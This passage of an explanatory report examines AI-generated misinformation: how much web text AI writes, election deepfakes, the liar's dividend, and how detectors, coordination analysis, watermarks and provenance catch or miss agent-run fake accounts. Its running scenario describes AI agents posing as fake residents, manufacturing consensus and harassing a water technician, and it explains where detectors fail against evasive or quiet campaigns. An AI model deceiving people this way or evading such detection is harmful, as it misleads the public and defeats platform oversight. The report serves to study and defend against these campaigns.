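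Many of the YouTube channels that repeatedly post these falsehoods have an obvious commercial motive, though some may have political ones. Most of the falsehoods don't look like the work of a foreign government. Health accounted for 43 per cent of them and the war in Ukraine for 23 per cent. The most common narrative was that diet or folk remedies can treat major diseases. One typical AI-made video featured "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an invented doctor in a white coat who claimed that honey raises testosterone. Her YouTube channel had 27,800 subscribers and earned money from its videos. On YouTube, 81 per cent of the eligible channels that repeatedly posted falsehoods appeared to earn advertising revenue, compared with 90 per cent of the credible ones.

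The fact-checkers looked for AI only in images and video, because AI-written text is hard to recognise by eye. The figures in the last column of the table are therefore minimums. On TikTok, false posts with AI visuals made up about 6 per cent of the posts on these subjects (0.25 × 0.24).

### How much of the web did AI write?

In 2022 a Europol report estimated that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Current estimates of the AI-generated share of web text range from a tenth to a half, largely because researchers count different things.

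*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 English-language pages from a July 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl, the public web archive. A detector found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing in 10 per cent of them. Many of the pages were older than ChatGPT, and among those with a publication date after its release, the share was 35 per cent. An earlier study of newly published websites, whose abstract appears in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026), also found a share of about 35 per cent for mid-2025.

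The share is higher among new articles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the firm Graphite ran a sample of 55,400 articles and lists through three detectors. Mostly AI-generated articles reached 48 per cent of new articles within two years of ChatGPT's release and have stayed around half since early 2025.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate for the whole web. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages in many languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, and it corrects for AI detectors' mistakes. By August 2026, AI had written or edited the text on about 24 per cent of pages. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

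| Estimate | What it counts | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Only those dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| FlowingData | New websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Axios, on Graphite's study | New English-language articles and lists, since early 2025 | About 50% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
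| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age in English only, August 2026 | 33% |

The first and last rows are hard to reconcile because both studies sampled English-language pages from the same archive, a month apart, and used the detector Open Pangram. However, Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with little text, added a second detector, and adjusted for AI text that the detectors miss.

The adjustment corrects for the human-written pages a detector flags by mistake and the AI-written pages it misses. If a detector flags 10 per cent of a sample, wrongly flags 1 per cent of human pages and catches 90 per cent of AI pages, the true share of AI pages is (10 − 1) / (90 − 1), or about 10 per cent. If it catches only 60 per cent of AI pages, the true share is (10 − 1) / (60 − 1), or about 15 per cent. For the adjustment to raise 10 per cent to 33, the detector would have to miss nearly three-quarters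 of AI pages. That seems too many, so the choice of pages probably explains part of the gap.

Detectors' false alarms matter most where AI text is rare. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on about 1 per cent of American government and university pages. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, the detector also flagged about 1 per cent of all pages from before ChatGPT existed, so most of the flagged government and university pages could be false alarms. Visokay and colleagues put the share on such sites at around 6 per cent.

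Detectors are much less reliable for a single text than for a large sample. Pew ran 62,370 pages through two versions of its detector, which agreed on 96 per cent of them, but most of those were pages that neither version flagged. Assuming the two versions flagged equal numbers of pages, Pew's figures imply that when one flagged a page, the other did so only about 63 per cent of the time. Wrongly flagging a text can harm its author. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies having used AI.

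None of these figures measures whether the content is true. If a dog-walking business tidies up the wording of its home page with a chatbot, the page counts as AI-edited. So would a page of accurate test results from Marrow Bay's council if the council did the same. Newspapers use AI as well. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers, which found AI use in roughly 9 per cent of the articles, mostly in small local papers.

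### Why pages aren't readers

These estimates count every page equally, regardless of how many people read it. Visokay and colleagues also sorted websites by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. The score approximates how much time someone following links at random would spend on the site. AI text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages in the top tier, which includes the Internet Archive and the Financial Times, and on 27.5 per cent of pages in the bottom tier, which consists mostly of sites for small businesses, local groups and individuals.

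Weighting the tiers by PageRank instead of by number of pages would lower the overall share from 24 per cent to between 15 and 21 per cent. PageRank is still a crude guide to attention, because people don't follow links at random. They reach pages through search engines, apps and feeds, and spend much of their time on platforms that Common Crawl barely covers.

Figures for automated traffic are even easier to misread. *Dream machine* (2026) cites a 2025 report by the security company Imperva, which found that 51 per cent of web traffic was automated and that "bad bots" made up 37 per cent. The bad bots include programs that copy websites or try stolen passwords but never post an opinion, so these figures don't show what share of commenters are fake. *Dream machine* also cites 2025 data from the network company Cloudflare, in which about 74 per cent of AI bot activity was collecting training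 data, 24 per cent was scraping, and only 1.7 per cent came from agents.

Exposure to false news varies greatly between people. In *Nature* in 2024, Budak and colleagues reviewed the research and argued that most people see little false or inflammatory content, while a small group already motivated to look for it sees a lot. In the Russian campaign of 2016, a tiny group of users likewise accounted for most of the exposures.

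The SIMODS audit is newer, but it can't test whether this is still true because it counts views without tracking who watched what. TikTok's 25 per cent could mean that everyone sees a similar mix, or that a minority watches little else. A feed that recommends videos from strangers might spread falsehoods more widely than the follower networks of 2016 did. Checking this would require records of what each person saw, and most of the platforms wouldn't even give SIMODS a random sample of public posts.

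### Whom people trust

The Reuters Institute surveys about 2,000 people in each of 48 countries and territories every year. Its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of people trust most news most of the time, down from 40 per cent a year earlier and the lowest since the institute began asking in 2015. In the United States the figure is 25 per cent, and among Americans on the political right it is 15 per cent.

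People trust the newer sources less. Only 22 per cent trust news on social media, and 20 per cent trust answers from chatbots. Yet 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news each week, and for the first time more people get news from social media and video networks (54 per cent) than from news organisations' own websites and apps (51 per cent). Many people are therefore getting news from sources they don't trust, probably because it is convenient.

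The Reuters Institute suggests that this shift partly explains the fall in trust, but the shift is too small to explain most of it. Over five years, the share of people who mainly get news from social media and video networks rose from 22 to 30 per cent. If trust among that additional 8 per cent fell by 15 points, from the average level to the level for social media, overall trust would fall by 1.2 points. It actually fell by 3 points in a single year. The Reuters Institute also points to political instability, politicians' attacks on journalists and declining trust in institutions generally.

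Worry about false news has increased too. Across the surveyed countries, 62 per cent of people are concerned about what is real and fake online, up 4 points in a year, and concern rose in every Western European country. These answers don't measure whether people have become worse at telling the difference, because a person may worry after being fooled or after repeatedly reading that others are.

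### Election reviews from 2024 to 2026

Most people look for AI falsehoods during elections. According to Michigan Public, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in January 2024 in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, and that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. PolitiFact also cites Bruce Schneier, a lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School, who said that AI did not drive the spread of two major false stories about people eating pets and about hurricane relief in the weeks before the general election.

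Simpler fakes made without AI, called "cheap fakes", were also more common than AI-generated content. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* cites a News Literacy Project count in which cheap fakes appeared seven times as often in the 2024 American election. In Bangladesh, they were over 20 times as common as deepfakes.

By 2025, political campaigns were using AI openly. A Republican candidate in Virginia debated an AI version of an opponent who had declined to debate him, and Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York posted and then deleted a deepfake ad about Zohran Mamdani (Route Fifty, *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns*, 2025).

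Political campaigns spent far more on promoting AI-generated ads in the midterm elections of November 2026 than in the 2024 cycle. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, and that groups affiliated with the Republicans were behind 90 per cent of the ads. The multiple is so large mostly because the 2024 amount was small, at most about $62,000 by implication. A month before the vote, Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, found that many of the ads didn't disclose their use of AI.

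The term "AI-generated" covers both deceptive and decorative content. One ad from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee showed a fake James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reading out his own old social media posts. *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (The American Prospect, 2026) notes that many viewers could miss the ad's tiny label. The ad wasn't an influence operation, because its sponsor was known, but it still showed voters invented footage of a candidate.

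Chatbots seem to have played a modest part in informing Americans about the 2026 election. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew survey in which 8 per cent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about it. An audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton found that chatbots were 92 to 95 per cent accurate on most questions about when, where and how to vote, but less accurate in Spanish. The paper summarises a meeting held days before the vote, so these findings don't cover election day or its aftermath.

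All such reviews depend on what somebody noticed. Advertising leaves records of who paid and how much, while an account posing as a neighbour in a private group leaves almost none. A deepfake that fooled everyone wouldn't appear on any list of deepfakes. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) recalls that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign publicly dismissed data-driven methods, and that its use of voters' social media data through Cambridge Analytica came out only later. The most important uses of AI in 2026 could also come out only later. Counting ads or fakes also can't show whether they changed any votes, because there is no comparable electorate that didn't see them.

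### Is misinformation limited by supply or by demand?

In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They noted that false content was already plentiful and that most people consumed little of it. Those who consumed more usually wanted it, often because they distrusted institutions or were strongly partisan, and they could already find as much as they liked. More false content would therefore compete for the same limited attention.

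Several results support them. AI's share of web pages kept growing between the two rounds of the SIMODS audit, but the share of false content stayed roughly level on four of the six platforms. LKM's network published almost 9,000 articles that drew little visible engagement. DC Weekly more than doubled its output with AI, but its biggest success was a carefully made story about yachts.

TikTok and YouTube are harder to explain this way. False content rose on both, and they also had the highest shares of AI-made falsehoods. If we remove the AI-made falsehoods from TikTok's October sample, its false share drops from 25 to about 20 per cent, the same as in spring, as we would expect if AI videos had added to the existing falsehoods instead of replacing them. But the spring sample must also have included some AI videos, which weren't counted, so the match may be a coincidence. The same calculation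 for YouTube gives about 10 per cent, still above the 8.5 per cent in spring.

The audit's findings on engagement also fit both sides' views. On X, accounts that repeatedly posted falsehoods received 11.9 interactions per post for every 1,000 followers, while credible accounts received 1.3. Science Feedback treats this "misinformation premium" as a sign that algorithms amplify misleading content. It could equally mean that these accounts' followers are more eager to interact, as the sceptics would predict. The credible accounts had about nine times as many followers on average, so a typical post from either group would have drawn roughly the same total interactions.

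The audience is not moving steadily towards unreliable accounts. On X, unreliable accounts gained followers faster than credible ones, at 1.4 per cent a month compared with 0.4 per cent. On TikTok, credible accounts grew faster, at 4.3 per cent a month compared with 1.6 per cent. There was no clear difference on the other platforms.

The sceptics' argument is strongest for articles and videos, which people choose to read, watch or ignore, and weaker for agents that talk to people. Few strangers were ever willing to talk patiently about tap water with each worried parent in Marrow Bay, so evidence that people already had enough false articles can't show that they would ignore such a conversation. Attention is still limited, but a personal reply may get more of it than another article would.

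### Harms that prevalence figures miss

Critics of the sceptics reply that a campaign can do damage without persuading a large audience of something false. One way is to create synthetic consensus. Suppose 300 fake residents of Marrow Bay post that they are worried about the water. SIMODS' fact-checkers would probably classify these posts as unverifiable, because they express feelings and opinions. Unverifiable posts count as legitimate content, so the fake posts would lower the measured share of falsehoods. On X, about 41 per cent of the posts that fact-checkers rated were unverifiable, and the audit wasn't designed to measure how many of those came from real people.

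This shows that synthetic consensus could go unmeasured, but not that it is common. There is still little evidence for it, because the agent campaigns reported so far have been crude and the experiments with several AI voices have been small.

Harassment can do damage with an even smaller audience. If the company's agents sent the technician who tests Marrow Bay's water 200 hostile messages a day, she might resign without anyone else seeing one. Fakes can also harm the people they depict, regardless of how many people believe them. The American Prospect describes a White House account that posted a photograph of a Black protester in Minnesota, altered to darken her skin and show her crying, and activists who used AI to "unmask" immigration officers. Because the software invents facial features, the result may look like someone uninvolved. Neither case involved autonomous agents.

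### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also make people doubt real things. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the advantage this gives dishonest people the "liar's dividend". If a genuine recording surfaced of the bottled-water company's director planning the campaign, he could say AI had made it. He wouldn't have to prove this if he could make enough people unsure whether the recording was real.

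In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found that politicians who dismissed a true report of a scandal as misinformation kept more support than those who didn't. This worked against written reports but largely failed against video. The experiments predate today's video generators, so such denials may now work better against video.

Checking a suspicious recording is also difficult. Only 16.5 per cent of the AI-made falsehoods in the SIMODS sample carried a visible label, so a viewer can infer very little from a missing label. Asking a chatbot may not help either. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, in which most chatbots couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even ones they had made themselves. The chatbots did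 consistently reject conspiracy theories about elections.

Experts quoted in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) worry that voters will start doubting what is real. Such doubt can also lead people to reject true claims. Suppose a resident reads 100 claims about public affairs, of which 12 are false, as in YouTube's sample. If she becomes 10 percentage points less likely to believe each claim, she will on average avoid 1.2 false beliefs and miss out on 8.8 true ones. General suspicion is useful only if most of what she reads is false, or if she can direct it at the false claims.

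The fall in trust that the Reuters Institute measured is consistent with this kind of general doubt, but its survey can't separate the effect of AI fakes from that of politics. Encouragingly, in the five countries where trust in news fell most, trust in individual news brands fell much less. People there seem to have become more suspicious of news in general while still relying on outlets they know. In Marrow Bay, the director's denial would be less likely to work if a local paper that residents trusted had obtained the recording and could explain where it came from.

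## Can accounts run by agents be detected?

Some accounts run by agents can be detected. Software now recognises long AI-written texts very well, and it can find networks whose accounts keep pushing the same message. It does much worse with short posts, single accounts and quiet campaigns. Fake accounts are also rare, so even a detector with a high accuracy rate may flag more genuine users than fake ones.

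A platform looking for the bottled-water company's agents in Marrow Bay could examine what each account writes, how it behaves, whether it is linked to other accounts, or where posts and users come from. The company that supplies the AI model may be able to spot the campaign earlier.

### Judging the text

Text detectors look for statistical differences between human and AI writing. Some measure how predictable each word is, because AI writing tends to be more predictable than human writing. Others are models trained on many examples of both to tell the two apart.

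These methods work very well on long texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, used 36,427 documents, including news, essays and fiction, with an average length of about 750 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, caught 97 per cent of the texts written entirely by AI, the same share as the specialised detector Pangram. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the finding that a general-purpose model can match its product does not favour the company.

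Detectors miss far more when AI has rewritten something a person wrote. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts, but labelled between 26 and 45 per cent of AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, depending on the field. The share it missed varied strongly with the version of the model that did the rewriting, so a detector's accuracy can change whenever a new model comes out.

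Social media posts are harder still, because they are short and informal. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics, including abortion and the war in Ukraine. Under ideal conditions, a detector recognised posts from standard models with up to 99 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply for models further trained on real tweets. When these models were involved, people classified posts correctly only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. The study used models and detectors from 2024 and earlier, so today's detectors may do better. Desai and colleagues' results don't settle whether they do, because a typical reply on a neighbourhood forum is far shorter than 750 words.

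Text detection also threatens anonymity. Desai and colleagues found that the models that recognise AI writing can often recognise individual people too. Without searching the web, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users. It also identified who wrote 55 per cent of 15,000 anonymous reviews of scientific papers. A tool that exposed "Dana, mother of two" as an AI could also help the company identify a real resident who criticised it under a false name.

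### Judging the account

Account detectors classify whole accounts as bots or people, without determining who wrote a particular post. They use features such as an account's age, posting rhythm and number of followers, and which accounts it follows. Developers train them on accounts already labelled as bots or people.

Detectors learn to recognize older bots. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that standard tests often exaggerate detectors' accuracy, and that detectors often fail on data from a later period or a different platform. It recommends testing them on real people who post as often as bots do. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026), detectors scored markedly lower on a simulated network of bots run by language models than on older collections of bots.

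*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors with people, using data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network. The network had 80 bots, and 86 of the 225 people recruited took an active part. The bots had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to gain influence while avoiding an automatic detector. This learning, rather than a language model, controlled the bots, so the results apply to AI agents only by analogy.

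Detectors trained on older data classified between 39 and 56 per cent of accounts correctly, which was no better than guessing, since about half of the accounts were bots. The participants were more precise. When the researchers gave more weight to reports from reliable participants, 67 per cent of the accounts flagged were bots. But the participants missed about half of the bots, mostly because nobody had reported them. The participants also didn't improve over the five days, though nobody told them whether their reports were right.

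Retraining the detectors on bots from the experiment helped a great deal, and combining them with human reports worked better than using either alone. A real platform could also retrain its detectors, but only after identifying some of the campaign's accounts by other means.

### Finding coordination between accounts

An agent can make one account look ordinary, but a campaign needs many accounts working towards the same goal, which can leave a pattern across them. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general method for finding such patterns. The method assumes that genuine users act more or less independently, so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination.

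In one case, 23 Twitter accounts took the same username within five days. People change usernames for many reasons, so no single change would have looked suspicious.

A small example from Marrow Bay shows the method's four main steps. The first is to represent each account by its actions, such as the words it uses, the images it posts, the times it is active or the links it shares. This example uses links, and each of the five accounts has shared four.

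| Account | Popular links | Obscure links |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Storm warning, football result | Laboratory blog, court record |
| Marcus | Storm warning, school closures | Laboratory blog, court record |
| Ines | Football result, school closures | Laboratory blog, court record |
| Ruth | Storm warning, football result | Laboratory blog, choir concert |
| Tom | Storm warning, football result | Bake sale, lost dog |

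No account looks odd by itself, since each mixes local news with more obscure interests. Counting shared links doesn't help much either. Dana has three links in common with Marcus, another of the company's personas, but also three in common with Ruth, who is a real person.

The second step is to compute how similar the accounts are, giving more weight to rare actions. A common formula for the weight is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared a given link. If 5,800 of the city's 10,000 accounts shared the storm warning, its weight is about 1. If only nine shared the court record, its weight is about 7. Suppose all the popular links weigh 1 and all the obscure ones weigh 7.

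We can then treat each account as a list of weights, with a length of √(1² + 1² + 7² + 7²) = 10. To get the similarity of two accounts, we square the weights of the links they have in common, add them up, and divide by the product of the two lengths. For Dana and Marcus, this gives (1 + 49 + 49) / (10 × 10) = 0.99. For Dana and Ruth it is 0.51, and for Dana and Tom it is 0.02.

The third step is to link accounts that are unusually similar. A fixed cut-off can mislead, because two people who post constantly will overlap a lot by chance. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how much similarity chance would produce. The method randomly reassigns the shared items many times, while roughly preserving how active each account is and how popular each item is. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both had a similarity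 of about 0.74. Chance would produce a similarity that high less than 1 per cent of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90 per cent of the time for the more active pair.

The fourth step is to examine the clusters. In the example, Dana, Marcus and Ines form one, while Ruth and Tom are outside it. Four links per account would be far too little evidence in practice, and Silva and colleagues require at least ten relevant posts from each account. A person has to look at what the cluster is doing, because the three could be members of a real residents' association.

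The method's main weakness is that ordinary users can also act alike. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that viral trends and shared identities have this effect. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues make the same point about grassroots movements, which often appear in sudden bursts. The method also can't detect deception. If forty real residents posted comments that the company's app had written for them, the residents would be coordinated, but none would be fake.

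### How well does the coordination method work?

Researchers have tested the method on real campaigns that Twitter exposed. They usually report a ranking score, which is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen campaign account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The best version of the detection method in Silva and colleagues' study scored an average of about 0.75 across nine operations. It scored perfectly on one Venezuelan operation and 0.97 on the Cuban one, but only 0.34 on one of the Iranian ones, where it rated ordinary users as more suspicious than the campaign's accounts. The average excludes accounts with too little activity to judge. In a Chinese operation, only 124 of 699 campaign accounts had enough activity.

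*Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) reports even weaker results from a different version of the method. The median score across 26 campaigns was 0.56, rising to 0.64 with the addition of information about which app had sent each post. This information can also connect campaigns that share no content. For example, 48 apps whose names began with "erased" appeared in campaigns linked to about a dozen countries, probably because the operators were renting the same service. X (formerly Twitter) has since removed this information from the data it offers researchers.

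Twitter took these campaigns down between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so outsiders using public data already struggled to find campaigns run by people and simple scripts.

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested the method against AI-written campaigns. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, then added campaigns of 5 to 20 invented channels. A language model wrote the invented channels' posts, including ordinary posts that served as cover. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew which channels belonged to one.

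Detectors that look for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting each worked only on campaigns that left that trace. A detector that compares the meaning of posts found every campaign that repeated its message often, even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English, and at least 87 per cent of its top suspects were correctly identified.

That is encouraging, because a campaign can vary its wording but still has to convey its message. Orlando and colleagues' simulated campaigners wrote very similar posts, so this method might catch them easily. But the detector did less well on quiet campaigns. It ranked their channels above most ordinary ones, with scores of 0.87 and 0.94, yet on average no more than one of its ten highest-ranked channels belonged to the campaign. The others were ordinary channels that resembled each other even more.

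If the detector were set to catch 80 per cent of the channels in the hardest campaign, it would also have flagged about 17 per cent of ordinary channels. It would have wrongly flagged 27 per cent of channels aligned with Iran, 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab ones, and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same sources naturally sound alike, so a platform that used this detector aggressively could punish some political communities much more than others.

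Antonakaki and Ioannidis also placed campaigns in a simulated version of Telegram, where AI agents played the ordinary channels. All the detectors failed, because the simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to each other as the real ones. This similarity is partly a flaw of the simulation, but genuine users may also start to sound alike if they let AI write more of their posts, which would make a campaign harder to detect.

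The simulation also showed that a campaign's success can cause false positives. Some ordinary channels picked up the campaign's narrative, and the detector then flagged many of them. In Marrow Bay, a real father who believed Dana and repeated her story could look like another of the company's accounts.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform has a million accounts and 1 per cent of them, or 10,000, are fake. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine ones.

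| | Fake accounts | Genuine accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,500 | 49,500 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 940,500 |

The detector flags 59,000 accounts, of which 9,500 are fake. Only about 16 per cent of its flags are correct, even though it could fairly be described as "95 per cent accurate". Genuine accounts outnumber fake ones so heavily that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. This is called the base-rate problem.

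Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few fake accounts. If the detector still catches 95 per cent of them, its flags become more reliable as follows.

| Genuine accounts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

Campaign accounts can make up much less than 1 per cent of the accounts being checked. One Russian campaign in Pote and colleagues' data had 20 accounts, alongside 25,550 ordinary accounts that had posted on similar topics. The detector in the first table would catch 19 of the 20 but wrongly flag about 1,280 ordinary accounts, so only 1.5 per cent of the accounts it flagged would belong to the campaign.

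Even text detectors with very few false alarms would flag many genuine users, because plenty of honest people use AI to translate or tidy up their posts. Desai and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, but that is the rate for mistaking human writing for AI writing. Suppose a tenth of the genuine users on the platform use AI in their posts. A perfect text detector would flag all 99,000 of them, along with the 10,000 fake accounts, so only 9 per cent of its flags would point to a fake account.

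A platform can combine different kinds of evidence. If a second detector with the same error rates checked the 59,000 flagged accounts, it would keep 9,025 fake ones and 2,475 genuine ones, so 78 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. If both mistake busy activists for bots, most of those activists would stay flagged after the second check.

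The harm done by a mistaken flag also depends on how the platform responds. Banning 49,500 genuine users would be a disaster, but having a person review the hundred most suspicious accounts might be sensible. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that would let users label or hide posts that probably come from a swarm. A mistaken label does less harm than a ban, but the researchers warn that swarms could manipulate the system by reporting legitimate opponents.

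### Checking origin

A platform could ask for evidence of where a post came from or whether a person is behind an account, rather than guess from behaviour. Three techniques could supply this evidence.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI system adds to its output. In a simple version for text, a secret key marks half of the possible next words as "green" at each step, and the model slightly favours them. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green words. A 200-word text without the watermark would have about 100 green words, and a count of 140 would be extremely unlikely to occur by chance.

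Watermarks are harder to detect in short posts. With the same preference for green, a watermarked 20-word reply would have about 14 green words, compared with 10 in ordinary writing, but about 6 per cent of human-written replies of that length would have 14 or more by chance. Rewriting the text can also weaken the pattern. The biggest weakness is that a watermark works only if the model's operator applies it, and people who run an open-weight model themselves can leave it out. A watermark need not reveal who used the model, but a company could design one that makes every marked text traceable to a customer.

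A provenance record instead documents genuine material. A camera or editing program attaches a note of when and how it made or changed a file, and signs the note with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature, and it will no longer match if somebody alters the file. If a Marrow Bay newspaper published a signed photograph of brown tap water, readers could confirm that the paper's camera had taken it and that nobody had edited it since.

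The signature doesn't prove that the picture shows what the caption claims. A missing record proves very little, because most files have no record and websites often remove the records that do exist. Provenance is also of little help with text, since a valid signature on Dana's post would show which account published it, but not that Dana exists. Details that make a record convincing, such as the time, place and device, can endanger someone who secretly films the police.

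A proof-of-personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one. An issuer might check a passport, meet the applicant or scan their eyes. With suitable cryptography, the holder can then prove to a platform that they have a valid credential without revealing their name. The platform can limit each person to one account, and two platforms can't tell that they are dealing with the same person.

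Requiring these credentials would make fake accounts much more expensive. At the price assumed earlier, a dollar per account per month, a campaign would pay $1,000 a month for 1,000 accounts. If it had to rent a credential for each account from a real person at $20 a month, it would pay $20,000 a month, and any of those people could talk to a journalist. But the credential proves only that a person obtained it. The holder may let an agent do all the posting, and campaigns that recruit real supporters would pass the check easily.

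Requiring credentials could seriously harm ordinary users. Somebody has to hold their passports or eye scans, at least briefly, and a careless or hostile issuer could keep a list of who received a credential. People without documents might lose access to public debate. An authoritarian government that controlled the issuer could refuse credentials to its critics or demand a system that reveals names. A platform could reduce these risks by making the check optional and labeling the accounts that pass, but fake accounts could then remain, unverified.

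### What model providers can see

A company that runs a language model on its own servers receives the operator's instructions before anything appears online. Those instructions can reveal far more than the finished post. For example, a comment about brown tap water looks innocent on its own, but the company could see that the operator had requested thirty such comments from thirty invented parents.

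The provider may also see a campaign being built, as Anthropic did when the Malaysian platform's developers used Claude to write its software. The provider can then ban the operators and alert platforms and authorities.

Much of what operators use AI for still looks harmless. The Iranian operators behind the invented journalists used ChatGPT partly to polish articles, as real journalists do. Operators can also conceal who they are by using someone else's credentials. Anthropic describes a hacking case in which criminals used a company's stolen AI credentials for about three weeks. Providers can find misuse only by examining what customers write, which may include private or confidential material.

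When operators run open-weight models on their own computers, the developer cannot see their instructions. Olejnik concludes that defenders should focus less on restricting access to models and more on disrupting campaigns and the infrastructure used to coordinate them.

Investigators can sometimes trace a post to the developer of the model that wrote it. Desai and colleagues found that leading models can identify the right developer for 98 per cent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a platform could use them to work out whom to alert. For eight other developers, the rate was at most 35 per cent. The models usually attributed texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. The technique therefore works best on text from companies that can already see their customers' prompts.

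### Meta's judgement that behavioural detection still works

In an August 2026 report, Meta judged that "behavioral detection approaches remain effective against AI-enabled influence operations". It found the networks in the report through their behaviour, technical traces and connections, which it considers hard to hide completely, even with AI.

Meta has much better evidence than outside researchers because it can see logins, devices and payments as well as public posts. The weak scores in the academic tests therefore probably understate what a platform can achieve. In its work on fraud, for example, Meta found about 575,000 mass-produced accounts in Pakistan that it believes someone was storing for later use. Most were dormant, so a text detector would have had no posts to judge. IntelEye's trouble with unusable accounts also fits Meta's view, though the company didn't explain why most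 of them failed.

The judgement is still based on the networks that Meta caught, one of which it found through a tip from OpenAI. Meta also has a commercial interest in reassuring users and advertisers.

Meta had not yet seen attackers use agents extensively. The success of its defences is therefore good evidence about people who use AI tools and about fixed pipelines, but weak evidence about swarms that adapt when a platform removes some of their accounts. Meta expects the defenders' advantage to be real but "likely not indefinite".

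Outsiders can measure what a platform misses by running a controlled test with a known amount of fake activity and counting how much gets through. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, tested several platforms' resistance to manipulation. Facebook and TikTok resisted better than the others, and nothing got through on TikTok. This gives Meta's claim some independent support, at least for Facebook. The centre couldn't properly compare the platforms' own enforcement records, because Meta published removal figures for Facebook but not for Instagram, and X published no updates during the test period.

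## Do corrections, warnings and counter-messages work?

Corrections work best against a specific false claim that somebody has already checked. People who see a good fact-check, or discuss the evidence with a chatbot, usually believe the claim less. Attempts to protect people in advance have worked less well, especially outside surveys, and researchers disagree about whether they improve people's judgement or only make them more doubtful. Most of this research concerns false claims, so it provides little evidence about campaigns that make it look as if most people hold a view when they don't.

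### Believing less and judging better

A measure can reduce belief in falsehoods without helping people tell true claims from false ones. Suppose a resident of Marrow Bay reads 20 claims about the city, ten true and ten false.

| | True claims she believes | False claims she believes | Claims she judges correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 7 | 4 | 13 of 20 |
| After a lesson that makes her doubt everything | 5 | 2 | 13 of 20 |
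| After a lesson that improves her judgement | 7 | 2 | 15 of 20 |

Both lessons halved the number of false claims she believed, so a study that measured only belief in false claims would rate the lessons equally. But the lesson in doubt also made her reject two true claims. Better studies therefore test people on both true and false claims and measure discernment, which is how much more they believe the true claims than the false ones.

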